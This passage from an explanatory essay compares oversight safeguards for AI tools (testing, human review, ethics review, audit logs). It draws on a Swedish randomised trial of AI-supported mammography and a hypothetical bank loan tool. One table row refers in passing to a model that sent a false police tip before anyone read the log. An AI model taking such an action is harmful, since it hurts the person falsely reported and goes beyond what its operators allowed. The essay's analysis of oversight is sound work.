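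| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening missed | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and that there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The new method was therefore within that limit, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers, since chance could easily explain the difference.

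The lower miss rate is statistically significant, but it may make the benefit look larger than it is. AI-supported reading found about 75 more cancers at screening, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. But most were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which screening is meant to find early.

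This replacement passes all three tests. The software examines the same images for the same disease, and it does so before anyone tells the woman her result. The researchers measured the misses in a randomised trial and followed the women for two years. The interval cancer results were published almost five years after the first enrolment, in April 2021.

The software also replaced only one of two readers within a single function, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. The results do not suggest that a hospital can stop testing new versions of the software or keeping records. Counting the interval cancers required records that linked screening results to later diagnoses.

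Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also tested AI without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference within the study's margin. Software may eventually replace both readers, but these figures cover only detection, and a screening programme would want to know about interval cancers before letting software read alone.

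The results also depend on what the hospital did before. In South Korea's national programme, one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to replace. Adding AI there raised detection by 13.8%, but as an extra check alongside the radiologist.

A bank could use the same method on a smaller scale. If two officers now read every large application, the bank could replace the second officer with a checking program on a randomly chosen half of the applications. It could then plant the same errors in both halves and compare the errors missed in each. Even a very good result would apply only to the second officer's job.

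### Twelve possible replacements

Replacing one of the four safeguards with a different one is harder, because they usually check different things. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, presents an auditing method that flags individual hiring decisions for possible bias. It describes the audit's results as "evidence for a person, not a verdict" and recommends that a person examine each flagged decision, because acting automatically on a false alarm could harm the candidates the audit should protect.

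Each of the four safeguards could replace any of the other three, which makes 12 possible replacements. For each one, the table gives a fault or failure that would be missed or caught too late, and the narrow condition under which the replacement could still work. Most of the examples come from the loan tool.

| Keep | Drop | What would get through | When it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Human review | The misleading file, because nobody reads the letter about the lost job | The system receives every relevant fact, and a trial finds no more failures without reviewers than with them |
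| Testing | Ethics review | The postcode, which makes the scores slightly more accurate | The tool is a new version with the same purpose, and the committee has already turned its concerns into test requirements |
| Testing | Audit log | The drift, which begins eight months after release | The bank uses the tool once, on a fixed batch of cases, and checks and keeps every result |
| Human review | Testing | The weekly-pay error, on every file where the officer doesn't redo the sum | There are so few cases that people can work out each one before they see the tool's answer |
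| Human review | Ethics review | The deception in the Zurich experiment, where researchers checked every comment | The tool has a single use, and the reviewer has the information and authority to reject its purpose |
| Human review | Audit log | The drift, because an officer sees one file at a time | Officers write down the inputs, version, score and reasons for each case, which amounts to keeping a log by hand |
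| Ethics review | Testing | The weekly-pay error, because the documents mention only "monthly income" | The committee stops the project, so there is nothing to test |
| Ethics review | Human review | The misleading file, which arrives long after the committee has met | The committee limits the tool to uses that don't affect individuals, such as forecasting total demand for loans |
| Ethics review | Audit log | A change after approval, such as using the nearest branch in place of the postcode | Never, while the bank is using the tool |
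| Audit log | Testing | The weekly-pay error, until an auditor finds it among people the bank has already refused | The tool runs silently, and nobody acts on its scores until an auditor has checked them |
| Audit log | Human review | The false police tip, which the model had sent by the time anyone could read about it in the log | The bank can undo every action completely, and someone reads the log before the action does any harm |
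| Audit log | Ethics review | The postcode, until the first audit, or for longer if the auditor checks only against the bank's own rules | The bank runs a small pilot that it can fully reverse, and the auditor can question its purpose and end it |
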